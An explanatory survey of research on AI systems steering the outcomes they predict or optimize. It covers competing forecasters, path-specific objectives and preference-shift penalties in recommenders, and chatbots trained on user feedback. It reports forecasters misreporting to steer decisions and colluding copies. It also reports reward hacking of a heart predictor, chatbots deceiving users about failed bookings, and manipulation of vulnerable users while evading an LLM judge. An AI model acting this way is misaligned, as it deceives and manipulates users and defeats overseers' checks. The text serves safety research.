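Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. A market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60 per cent for developer A and 80 per cent for developer B. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 per cent. She can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, so she understates B's chance to get the manager to hire A.

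The same can happen with Hudson's joint score if the rival shares the market's beliefs. If the manager averages the two forecasts, the better-informed predictor can claim that B is sure to be late. The manager then hires A, and the predictor gains 0.1², or 0.01. If the manager instead believes the more favourable forecast, he uses the rival's 80 per cent for B, so the predictor would have to exaggerate A's chance to 81 per cent to get A hired. It would then lose slightly, because its forecast would miss by 11 points and the rival's by 10. Against a rival that put A's chance at 50 per cent, the same exaggeration would gain about 0.028.

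In the fuel town, the direction of steering depends on the rival's mistake. If the rival always says 0.5, its expected error is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it doesn't change the publisher's best report, which is again 0. But if the rival doesn't know that drivers react, and always says 0.3, the correct figure for a week without a forecast, the publisher's expected score is 0.10a − 0.03 and its best report is 1. The publisher then announces that a shortage is certain, which raises the risk to 70 per cent, as far as it can get from the rival's 30 per cent.

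Hudson is less worried about unequal knowledge when one model plays both sides, and notes that the slightly different forecasts in the simulation didn't lead to dishonesty. Those differences were small and random, though, and two models trained separately could differ widely on particular subjects. Hudson has also looked for a joint score that works when predictors have private information, and now doubts that one exists. When a decision-maker chooses an action, the choice is evidence about the rival's forecast for it. A predictor therefore scores best by forecasting what will happen given that the action is chosen, which may differ from what it currently believes about the action. Hudson conjectures that predictors could reach the same beliefs by repeatedly publishing forecasts and learning from each other's, but they might also mislead each other in early rounds to score better later.

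### Collusion

Two predictors can't raise their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. But if they agree to predict, falsely, that extra care kills 95 per cent of patients, each still has an expected score of zero, just as it would if both were honest. The theorem rules out such an agreement because either predictor could gain 0.56 by breaking it.

That gain exists only for a predictor that treats its rival's report as fixed. A predictor that expects its copy to reason the same way will assume that both tell the truth or both lie, so it expects a score of zero either way. For the companies with identical counterfactual oracles, the same reasoning could bring back the reward for steering. With joint scoring, it leaves the predictors indifferent, so they could pursue some other goal without losing points. Using copies therefore helps with unequal knowledge but also makes coordination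 easier. Hudson acknowledges that the argument for copies works only if each copy regards only its own forecast as under its control, and that ensuring this is an open problem.

In a forum post that introduced the idea, Hudson and Treutlein replied that predictors would collude like this only if they were planning for the long term. They argued that zero-sum training makes such planning less likely to develop, since a predictor gains nothing by making future questions easier for both sides. They also saw an advantage in the predictors behaving similarly, because the design works best when both are equally capable in the same situations. During training, each update rewards a predictor for breaking a shared lie, as long as training sometimes tries the action they are lying about, but nothing corrects a pair that starts to cooperate after training ends.

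A predictor that can do more than make forecasts can also win by changing the outcome. If everyone expects Bob to win an election, it could forecast a victory for Alice and then bribe Bob to withdraw. This would raise its own score and lower its rivals' scores, so subtracting their scores from its own would reward the bribe. Hudson replies that a predictive model can, by default, only predict.

### Adding competition to pretraining

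In pretraining, a language model learns from existing text. Its predictions can't influence that text, so there is no steering for competition to remove. Subtracting a rival's score on the same text also leaves the model's own gradient unchanged. Hudson agrees that this makes the method hard to incorporate into pretraining.

One option is to train out any steering in a controlled setting after pretraining, which was part of the reason for the unlearning experiment. Hudson thinks this might be safe if the model is myopic. Another is to mix artificial decision problems into pretraining. Human decisions would probably cost too much, but simple AI decision-makers could respond to the forecasts, and older models could write large numbers of examples. The model might learn to avoid steering only in problems that look like the training examples. Hudson considers this somewhat unnatural for a model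 to learn, but the simulation used the same kind of environment throughout, so it didn't test whether the model would avoid steering in other kinds.

### The cost of a rival

Training a second predictor from scratch roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Sharing most parameters between the two predictors, or using a saved earlier version of the first as the second, reduces this considerably. In Hudson's simulation, a single model supplied both forecasts. With any of these methods, each scored question still needs two forecasts.

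The number of actions can add far more work. A vague description of an action leaves room for steering, so the decision-maker has to describe each option in detail. In Hudson's example, someone choosing between restaurants asks how lunch at each would turn out, without saying what they would order. A predictor could then influence what they order, such as by making them expect a disappointing meal so that they choose something cheap. Listing each dish as a separate option would solve this, but the list could be very long.

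Hudson proves that the decision-maker can search such a list by repeatedly splitting it in half. At each step, the predictors forecast what will happen if the final choice comes from each half, and the decision-maker keeps the better half. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons, or 40 forecasts from two predictors, instead of 2,048 for the full list. A separate predictor, scored only on its own accuracy, could shorten the search to one comparison by guessing which option will win. The decision-maker would then compare that option with all the others taken together.

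## Path-specific objectives: leaving influence on preferences out of the score

Subtracting a rival's score cancels the benefit of an easier outcome, whatever made it easier. A designer who knows exactly what the system shouldn't steer can cancel only the benefit of steering that. For example, a video service may want its recommender to score better for showing viewers what they already like, but not for changing what they like. Farquhar and colleagues designed path-specific objectives for such cases in the 2022 paper that also restates the test for control incentives. Their method scores each action as if users' preferences had developed the way they would have under a default action.

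### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their main example is users' preferences. Few designers could write down which tastes or political views users ought to have, and many would think it wrong to try. In other cases the difficulty is legal or practical. The law may forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a share price, and a system that tampers with its own reward mechanism can also disable the penalty for tampering.

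The rest of the environment is *robust* state, which includes things a designer can assign a value to without much worry, such as the bandwidth that videos use.

Leaving preferences out of the reward formula doesn't protect them, because a viewer's tastes still affect her clicks.

### The objective

Let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, and Z(a) the preferences that would follow from a. Ordinary long-run training maximizes the expected value of

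U(a, Z(a)),

where U is the total reward over all later steps. The path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z(ā)).

The action affects the robust state as usual, but the preferences are those that would have followed from the default. For later steps, the calculation assumes the system follows the policy it currently expects to use.

In the earlier example, pushing cookery videos raised a recommender's error by 0.02 in the first month but lowered its total error over the year by 0.09. The path-specific objective calculates error using the tastes the viewer would have had without the push, so the later reductions disappear and only the 0.02 increase remains.

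A myopic recommender also has no incentive to influence the viewer's preferences, but it gives up every other long-term benefit too. For example, asking the viewer which languages she speaks might annoy her today but improve her recommendations for a year. A path-specific recommender has a reason to ask, unlike a myopic one, because her answer changes what the system knows about her without changing what she likes.

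### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. With ordinary training, the agent learns to push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path.

Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is the delicate state, and its default value is on the path. The reward is calculated using that default, so the short path earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person. The agent therefore takes the long path and earns 1 point.

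The agent still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. In another version, the agent takes a random action one time in ten and occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. The person is then in the river when the agent next chooses, so the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases.

| Agent | Average reward | Average with a penalty of 11 for each push |
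|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random one time in ten | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The penalty represents what the designer actually wants. In this small example the designer could add it to the reward, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty. If an outer loop chose agents by ordinary reward, it would select whichever of the two path-specific agents accidentally influences preferences more, because that influence increases its reward.

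### Choosing the default

The designer has to choose a default and decide how to estimate the preferences that would follow from it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | Version in their recommender experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that a trusted policy would have produced | A policy that recommends articles at random |
| State | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually develop | Each reader's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step |
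| Fixed | Those at the start | Readers' initial interests |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. The fixed baseline needs only a record of the user's initial preferences, and works if these would change little anyway. If it is used for too long, the record becomes outdated, and recommendations to a twenty-year-old would be scored by what she liked at fifteen.

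The estimate must not depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. It also shouldn't depend on the system's current policy, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

The choice of default can determine what the forecaster reports. In the fuel town, the delicate state is how drivers behave. If the default is to publish nothing, the scored shortage rate is 0.3, so the forecaster reports 0.3, as a counterfactual oracle would. If the default is to publish a forecast d, the best report is 0.2 + 0.5d, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 depending on d. If each week's default is the previous week's forecast, the reports move toward 0.4, as they do under repeated retraining.

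Unlike a fuel forecaster, which can stay silent, a recommender has to show something. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) face this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in an example where a system chooses between news and clickbait. They treat news as the default because a site that ranked content by upvotes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

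### The news service again

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, again with population-based training every ten steps. Twenty recommenders ran for 2,000 steps, making ten recommendations per step and earning a point for each click.

The researchers treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty (how likely they were to return) as robust, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that population-based training used for selection, so that it measured how well each recommender would have done if readers' interests had followed the baseline. This corrected the outer loop, which had revealed the incentive in the original experiments.

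Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in readers' interests compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping produced less drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

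Loyalty kept changing at much the same rate under every method, as the researchers intended. But a recommender could still raise its score by keeping predictable readers and losing the rest, which makes its clicks easier to predict. Treating loyalty as delicate too would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the incentive to bring readers back by serving them well.

### Why side effects have to be harmless

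Under the path-specific objective, the designer computes the score in a modified causal diagram that has no arrows to preferences from the system's actions or from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state are removed because a recommendation can affect how often a viewer visits, and her visits can affect her tastes. Without either set of arrows, no path runs from the action through preferences to the score, which removes the control incentive.

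A poor estimate of how preferences would have developed leads to poor recommendations. But the recommender still can't raise its score by changing anyone's preferences, as long as the diagram includes every way it could change them.

The deleted arrows represent influences that still exist in the real world, so the viewer may grow fonder of cookery, as she did under honest forecasts. The recommender would make the same choice whether or not her tastes were going to change. Selecting by the path-specific score, unlike selecting by real clicks, doesn't reward the change.

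The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences in many directions. Their counterexample is a user whose present views make her most interested in content that would radicalize her. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize her would still do so by showing her the content that interests her most.

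A single example can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues see no general way to prove that one is stable. The simulated news service is unstable because even random recommendations cause some drift. Accurate ones cause more because they repeat the same topics. The researchers interpret decoupled approval and context swapping as versions of their method, and add that both rely on the same assumption, though their proponents had not acknowledged it.

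Carroll and colleagues think this assumption is too weak a basis for safety. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would under inaction, whether or not the difference improves the score. Under this definition, harmful side effects count against an objective as much as deliberate steering does. This is useful for judging what will happen to users. Farquhar and colleagues' narrower definition is better for predicting what a more capable learner would do, because a learner that can't improve its score by changing tastes has no incentive to get better at changing them.

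### What experiments can't measure

A designer can estimate the path-specific score from experiments if the score covers only one step. A counterfactual oracle does this by withholding some of its forecasts. Experiments generally aren't enough when the score covers several steps.

Suppose that a service can show its viewers a cookery video today or the default, a random video. Half of the viewers would return next week after the cookery video, and half would return after the random one. Viewers who return acquire a taste for cookery, and the others don't. Next week, the service earns a point for each viewer who returns and has this taste. To score the cookery video, the designer has to combine whether a viewer returns after the cookery video with the taste she would have had after the random one.

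If the same viewers would return after either video, the average score is 0.5. If the cookery video brings back exactly the viewers the random video would have lost, the average is 0. A randomized trial can't distinguish these cases, because each viewer sees only one of the two videos and half of each group returns in both cases.

The difficulty comes from the return visit, which affects the score both directly and by changing tastes, while the objective counts only the direct effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect when a variable affects the outcome through both a counted path and an excluded one. In the model that Farquhar and colleagues use, the robust state does this from the first step onward.

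A simulation gets around this because the designer can run the same simulated viewer twice, with the same random events, and show her a different video each time. The result is only as good as the model of the viewer. Records of past recommendations are an obvious source for such a model, but they can mislead. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a service has access to all the information behind its own recommendations, so its records should in principle contain no hidden common causes. Confounding arises when a model leaves out some of that information. For example, if the service recommended cookery videos to people who had searched for recipes, a model without the search history would attribute to the videos an interest in cookery that those people already had.

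Another option is to calculate a range for the effect instead of a single value. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) does this for policy decisions such as choosing a drug treatment. It derives bounds on the harm a policy causes through a particular causal path, and suggests choosing the policy with the greatest average benefit among those whose bound is acceptable. The bounds still depend on a correct model with no unmeasured common causes, and they can be wide. In the example of the returning viewers, the range is 0 to 0.5, which includes every possible answer.

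The designer also has to decide which parts of the environment count as preferences, and then at least partly observe them. Farquhar and colleagues list both among the obstacles to using the method, along with the ethical question of what should count as delicate.

### What users lose

The agent on the path gives up 9 of its 10 points, which is what its designer wants. In other settings the method also removes influence that people would welcome. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method in two simple games by cutting the path from one player's signal to the other player's decision.

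In one game, the signaller is strong nine times out of ten. It can defend or retreat, and its opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. With ordinary training, the signaller learned to defend every time, bluffing when it was weak. With the path-specific objective, it retreated when weak. Under the game's payoffs, this honesty lowers its average reward only from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the other game, the signaller knows which of three numbers is correct and the other player bets on one. The signaller usually earns a reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it earns more by misleading the other player. All of its reward comes through the other player's decision, so it learned nothing when the objective excluded that path. The other player can then only guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

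Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects any that fail. With shielding, the signaller learned to be honest and useful in both games. But the method requires a safe policy to start from and a precise definition of the behaviour to forbid, which designers usually don't have for changes in taste.

A path-specific objective can also stop a recommender from introducing people to new interests. Suppose a viewer opens half of the cookery videos recommended to her and 10 per cent of the jazz concerts, but would open 60 per cent of the concerts after the first ten recommendations. Over 100 recommendations, cookery would bring 50 clicks and jazz would bring 55, so ordinary long-run training favours introducing her to jazz. With her tastes held at their present level, jazz would bring only 10 clicks, so the path-specific recommender never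 suggests it.

The same arithmetic would apply if the concerts were conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two stories that have the same mathematical structure. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change, and in the other, a system nudges a tired person into exercising. Under a path-specific objective with inaction as the default, the system leaves both people alone, because the objective doesn't distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence.

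#### Discovering a taste or changing one

The viewer may have liked jazz all along. Recommending it would then change only the service's information about her, and the path-specific objective would allow it. But in both cases, the service would record more clicks on jazz after recommending it more often. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how such a taste can stay hidden. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows it to her, so she produces little evidence that could correct the estimate. Temporarily showing her more of the category makes her responses more informative.

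A designer who treats measured clicks as a viewer's preferences will sometimes mistake the discovery of an existing interest for a change in taste and give the recommender no credit for it. To avoid this, the model would have to separate the interests the viewer already has from those the recommendations create.

#### Harm that no longer lowers the score

Cutting the path through preferences also keeps the score from reflecting some kinds of harm. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, sensational headlines attract more clicks at first but leave the reader disillusioned. Suppose that while she trusts the service, she opens 50 per cent of honest articles and 70 per cent of clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, she opens only 20 per cent of articles of either kind. Over ten articles, honest headlines bring 5 clicks and clickbait brings 2.5, so an ordinary long-run recommender gets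 a higher score by keeping her trust.

If her trust counts as delicate and the default is honest news, the path-specific score is calculated as if she remains trusting. Clickbait then scores 7 clicks, so the recommender chooses it even though she clicks only 2.5 times.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. Left alone, he would keep his ambition and never act on it. The path-specific objective scores his whole future by that ambition, so an assistant trained on it would urge him to write poetry, even after he came to hate it.

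They worked out the best policy under this objective for five examples. In their judgement, which they say readers may dispute, it behaves badly in the clickbait and poet cases, and well or acceptably in the conspiracy theorist and tired person cases, where it does nothing. They found the fifth case hard to judge.

The designer could prevent the clickbait by treating the reader's trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. The recommender would then lose clicks when it disappointed her, but it would also gain from winning her trust, whether or not it deserved it.

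## Penalties on estimated preference shift

A designer who treats a reader's trust or taste as delicate removes its effect on the score entirely. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to leave that effect in place and penalize the recommender for using it.

1. Learn from past records how users' preferences respond to recommendations.
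2. Simulate how those preferences would move under a new recommender.
3. Compare the movement with shifts that the designer considers safe.
4. Include the comparison in the score that trains the recommender.

A company could also stop after the third step and use the comparison as an audit before launch.

### Learning how users change

A video service has a record of the page it showed a viewer and the clip she picked, but no record of her preferences. Carroll and colleagues link the two with an assumed choice model. If u stands for her preferences and x for an item, both written as vectors, the probability that she picks x is proportional to

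(share of x on the page) · e^(β x·u).

The product x·u is large when the item suits her, and β sets how closely she follows her tastes. At β = 0 she picks at random. Suppose she picks cookery nine times out of ten. She probably likes it if cookery fills half the page, but if it fills nine tenths, her picks are no evidence that she does.

A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from the history of pages she was shown and items she picked. The choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the recorded picks. To simulate a new recommender, a program takes a page from it, samples a pick from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats.

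The designer has to supply the choice model. A viewer who picks cookery 70 per cent of the time may have a mild taste for it that she follows closely or a strong taste that she follows loosely, and the records fit both. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences is probably too difficult without some assumption about how people choose. In their tests, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage. A worse model did more damage, but it also made the network worse at predicting picks, which a real service could notice.

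### The penalized objective

Let uₜ be the user's preferences at step t under the new recommender, xₜ the item she picks, and vₜ the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. Engagement is xₜ·uₜ. The measure of unwanted shift is

D(v) = Σ 𝔼[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ],

the engagement that her picks earn under her actual preferences, minus what the same picks would earn under the safe ones.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for v. One is the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other is her "natural" preferences, rₜ, which they define as those she would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender then maximizes

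Σ 𝔼[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁D(u₀) − ν₂D(r),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the price of each kind of shift. Each D contains the engagement term, so as long as ν₁ + ν₂ is below 1, the objective can be rescaled to

Σ 𝔼[xₜ·uₜ + w₁ xₜ·u₀ + w₂ xₜ·rₜ],

with each w equal to ν / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂). The experiments set both weights to 1, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. The recommender therefore earns credit for items that suit the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have been.

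### Users on a circle

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's taste and each item are represented as directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when an item points the same way as the user's taste, 0 when it is at right angles, and −1 when it points the opposite way. Users' tastes start at around 130 degrees.

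The researchers made β depend on where a user's taste lies. It is 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, so users near 270 degrees choose much less randomly. With an even mix of items on the page, the choice model gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per pick at 80 degrees and about 0.86 at 270 degrees. A recommender that moves users to 270 degrees gains engagement because their choices become more predictable.

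Each user expects later pages to resemble the most common items on the present one, and tends to adopt tastes that would make those pages more enjoyable. Under random recommendations, tastes drifted mostly toward 80 degrees on the circle. Reinforcement learning without a penalty moved tastes to the other side and concentrated them there.

The user model was trained on 10,000 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, with a quarter held out for validation. In half of the trajectories, an earlier recommender picked pages at random from a set that each favoured one kind of item. In the other half, it showed an even mix four times out of five. The records therefore covered conditions close to the random baseline. This made the task easier than it would be on a real service, where records come mostly from recommenders designed to hold people's attention.

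### What the penalty bought

Carroll and colleagues first ran training with the users' exact dynamics, to separate the penalty's effect from errors in the learned model. They compared long-term reinforcement learning with myopic training.

| Recommender | Engagement, actual tastes | Engagement, initial tastes | Engagement, natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
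| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-term training earned the most engagement, by showing people items that their earlier selves would, on balance, not have wanted. The penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. That is a 30 per cent loss of engagement, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The penalized long-term system earns less engagement than the unpenalized myopic one, so a company that had adopted reinforcement learning to increase engagement would lose the entire gain.

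The penalized systems were also trained on this sum, so its rise shows that training worked but is weak evidence about whether users were better off. Plots of the users' tastes are more independent evidence, and they show that tastes stayed closer to both baselines under the penalized long-term system.

When the recommenders were trained on the learned user model and tested on the true dynamics, engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48 and the sum rose from 3.36 to 15.52. So the learned model was good enough to train a recommender that mostly did not change these users' tastes.

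### Why the incentive survives

The objective still includes engagement under the user's actual tastes, so shifting those tastes toward ones that produce more engagement raises that term, though whether it raises the total score depends on the weights. If both baseline terms have weight w, the figures in the table give a score of 7.49 − 1.17w for the unpenalized long-term recommender and 5.28 + 10.78w for the penalized one. The unpenalized recommender, which moves everyone across the circle, therefore scores higher when w is below about 0.18.

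In this simulation, the penalty therefore outweighs the incentive to steer users but doesn't remove it. The right penalty weight depends on how much a service can gain from steering, which may change when the service adds a new kind of content or plans further ahead. An outer loop that selects recommenders by engagement alone would also undo the penalty, since it would select the unpenalized recommender, with engagement of 7.49, over the penalized one, with 5.28.

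The baseline terms add an incentive of their own because, unlike a path-specific objective, they score the items the user actually picks, which depend on her present tastes. Suppose a viewer arrives liking cookery and indifferent to travel. She picks cookery from a mixed page 90 per cent of the time if her tastes hold, but 10 per cent of the time if she turns to travel. Under her initial tastes, cookery is worth 1 and travel 0, so this shift lowers the initial-preference term from 0.9 to 0.1 per pick. The recommender therefore has an incentive to stop her from developing an interest in travel, even if she would have discovered it through a friend.

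D isn't a true distance either, because it can be negative. For the penalized long-term recommender, D(u₀) is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. Its users picked items that fit their old tastes better than their current ones, and the objective rewarded this.

Other shifts go unpenalized because D counts only the items a user picks. If a viewer likes cookery and jazz equally and sees only cookery until she can't stand jazz, her taste for cookery hasn't changed, so D is zero. But her tastes have narrowed, which makes her easier to predict. This problem doesn't show up on the circle, where a taste can't move toward or away from one item without also moving relative to most others.

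### A recommender trained against its own user model

Before launch, a service has only the learned model's estimate of how far users' preferences will shift. Carroll and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual shifts for four long-term recommenders.

| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact dynamics, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on exact dynamics, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
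| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank both penalized systems above both unpenalized ones, which is what the researchers needed to show, but they are too favourable to the systems that shift users' preferences most. Most of the error is in the natural-preference term, which the model estimates at 2.05 for the unpenalized system trained on exact dynamics, when the true value is −1.09. To estimate this term, the model has to infer a user's initial preferences from her later behaviour and then predict how they would have developed under other recommendations. In separate tests, such predictions were less accurate than the model's other estimates.

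The learned model also ranks the two penalized systems in the wrong order. It scores the one trained on it higher, 15.15 to 14.87, though the other is actually better. The difference is small and may not recur in other training runs, but one would expect it when a recommender searches for whatever the model rates highly, since some of those high ratings are mistakes. A stronger optimizer would search more thoroughly and probably find more of them.

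Developers at Meta found that a model that ranks existing chatbots well can still be a poor target for training new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, a reaction users leave on about one message in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained directly on hearts, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave them. When Han and colleagues made the prediction part of the chatbot's reward, heavy optimization led the chatbot to keep ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use hearts to close a conversation warmly, and the chatbot had learned to write goodbyes that raised the predicted chance of a heart.

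The same risk applies to a penalty, because a recommender can lower its *estimated* shift by changing people in ways the user model doesn't detect. Using the estimate only to audit recommenders reduces this risk, provided the company doesn't keep retraining them until one passes.

### Which baseline to trust

Carroll and colleagues don't claim that either baseline is right. They call initial preferences a "very crude" proposal and describe the safe shifts as a region to stay near when nobody can say which shifts are good. Combining several flawed baselines is meant to hedge against each one's flaws.

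Natural preferences have the better rationale. The researchers would like to know how a user's tastes would develop if she could see everything on offer and had full control over her own development. They can't get data on such a person, so they use random recommendations, which at least take the choice away from the recommender. In the simulation, random pages contain every direction equally. A real catalogue is uneven, and creators have filled it with whatever the last recommender rewarded. If two thirds of the clips are sensational for that reason, a random page will be two thirds sensational, and the "natural" taste will partly result from the old recommender's influence. Simulated users must also pick something from every page, whereas real users would soon leave a service that recommended at random, so their later tastes would go unrecorded.

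Initial preferences are much easier to estimate, but using them as the baseline can lock people in. In the 2024 paper that introduced Derek the poet, Carroll and colleagues give numbers for the example of the man who becomes a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracy videos are worth −100 to Bob at first and 100 once he believes them, and he returns to his former views whenever the service stops showing them. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If Bob starts as a sceptic, converting him lowers engagement by 100 at the first step and raises it by 100 at each later one, for a net gain of 800 over ten steps. Each baseline term with a weight of 1 subtracts 1,000, so the penalized recommender leaves him alone.

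If Bob already believes the videos when he joins, showing him more scores 100 under his present views and 100 under his initial ones, but soon scores −100 under the views he would have without the service. With equal weights, the total favours keeping him a conspiracy theorist by 100 per step. Two of the three terms reflect whatever influenced him before he arrived, perhaps on another platform. The 2024 paper points out that retraining the baseline from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because a locked-in person may confirm that he wants to stay as he is.

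### Changes that people would welcome

A baseline of natural preferences avoids some of this, but it also discourages any improvement in preferences that would not have happened anyway. A language course, a therapy programme or a good music service is valuable partly because it changes what people enjoy. The penalty is as large for those changes as for manipulation that shifts preferences equally far. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of caution, since no list of safe shifts will be complete.

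Some designers of recommenders deliberately try to shift users' tastes. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes proactive recommendation, which gradually leads users toward chosen topics while keeping them satisfied. Its proponents hope to draw people out of filter bubbles and to place advertisements more effectively. Most of this work does not explain clearly how to choose the topics. A penalty on every shift would block both uses, so designers could not use it to prevent one while permitting the other.

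The 2024 paper considers two stricter alternatives to a penalty. The first allows only recommendations under which preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, and maximizes engagement within that limit. In most of the paper's examples, this allows only inaction. The second accepts a policy only if every version of the person, before and after any change, likes it at least as well as inaction. It could approve a change that every version would welcome, but one version's objection is enough to rule a policy out. It therefore leaves Bob alone, but it also rules out nudging the tired person into exercising, because the two examples have the same numbers.

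#### A budget in place of a price

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences. They propose that a system maximize its estimate of a person's well-being within fixed limits on how it may change that person. Unlike a penalty, a limit can't be outweighed by a large enough gain in engagement. The system can still gain from steering within the limit, so it has an incentive to steer as far as the limit allows.

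Their limits depend on a richer account of preferences than a direction on a circle. People have momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments and general values, and these can conflict. One limit caps the total conflict between these layers over time:

Σ γᵗ · D_coh(t) ≤ ε,

where D_coh(t) measures how far the layers disagree about what to do at step t, γ discounts later conflict, and ε is the tolerance. This can distinguish cases that the penalty treats alike. If the tired person has long wanted to get fit, a nudge to exercise brings her wants into line with her goals and uses none of the allowance. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method can't represent this, because what it calls preferences are only whatever explains a person's next pick, as they acknowledge.

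Another constraint limits how much a person would regret the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. On its own, this offers little protection against a system that can change those preferences, since the contented conspiracy theorist has no regrets. The 2024 paper objects to scoring by final preferences for the same reason. Kanwal and Tran offer their formulas as a starting point, and anyone using them would still have to measure the layers and choose each tolerance.

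### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers must also choose how much weight to give user approval when they combine it with other training goals. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart either 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests on Meta's chatbot, the heavier weight raised the rate of hearts by 28 per cent and the lighter one by 9.7 per cent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell with both weights, and helpfulness fell further with the heavier one. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward for hearts discouraged even appropriate refusals, and the developers relied on the safety reward to counteract this. None of the three rewards measures whether the chatbot is changing its users.

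*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that suggests what such a measure would have to detect. The researchers repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly if she tries it and enjoys it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users tried the harmful thing. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it has the same structure as the recommender problem, since changing the user early makes her easier to please later.

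In a therapy setting, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognize those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. This kind of harm barely changes an average. If a system shifts 2 per cent of users by five points each, the average shift is 0.1, about the size of the sampling error in the recommender experiment. A learned user model could also be badly wrong about such a small group and still predict most people well. A limit on the shift for each user would be harder to evade than a limit on the average, but only if the user model's estimates are accurate for unusual users.

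Williams and colleagues also tried to suppress the behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, had little effect on the harm but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped more. In a booking task, though, this filter led the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead of telling them that failed bookings had succeeded, and the judge was less likely to catch the new behaviour. A penalty based on an imperfect estimate of influence would likewise push a model toward influence that the estimate misses.

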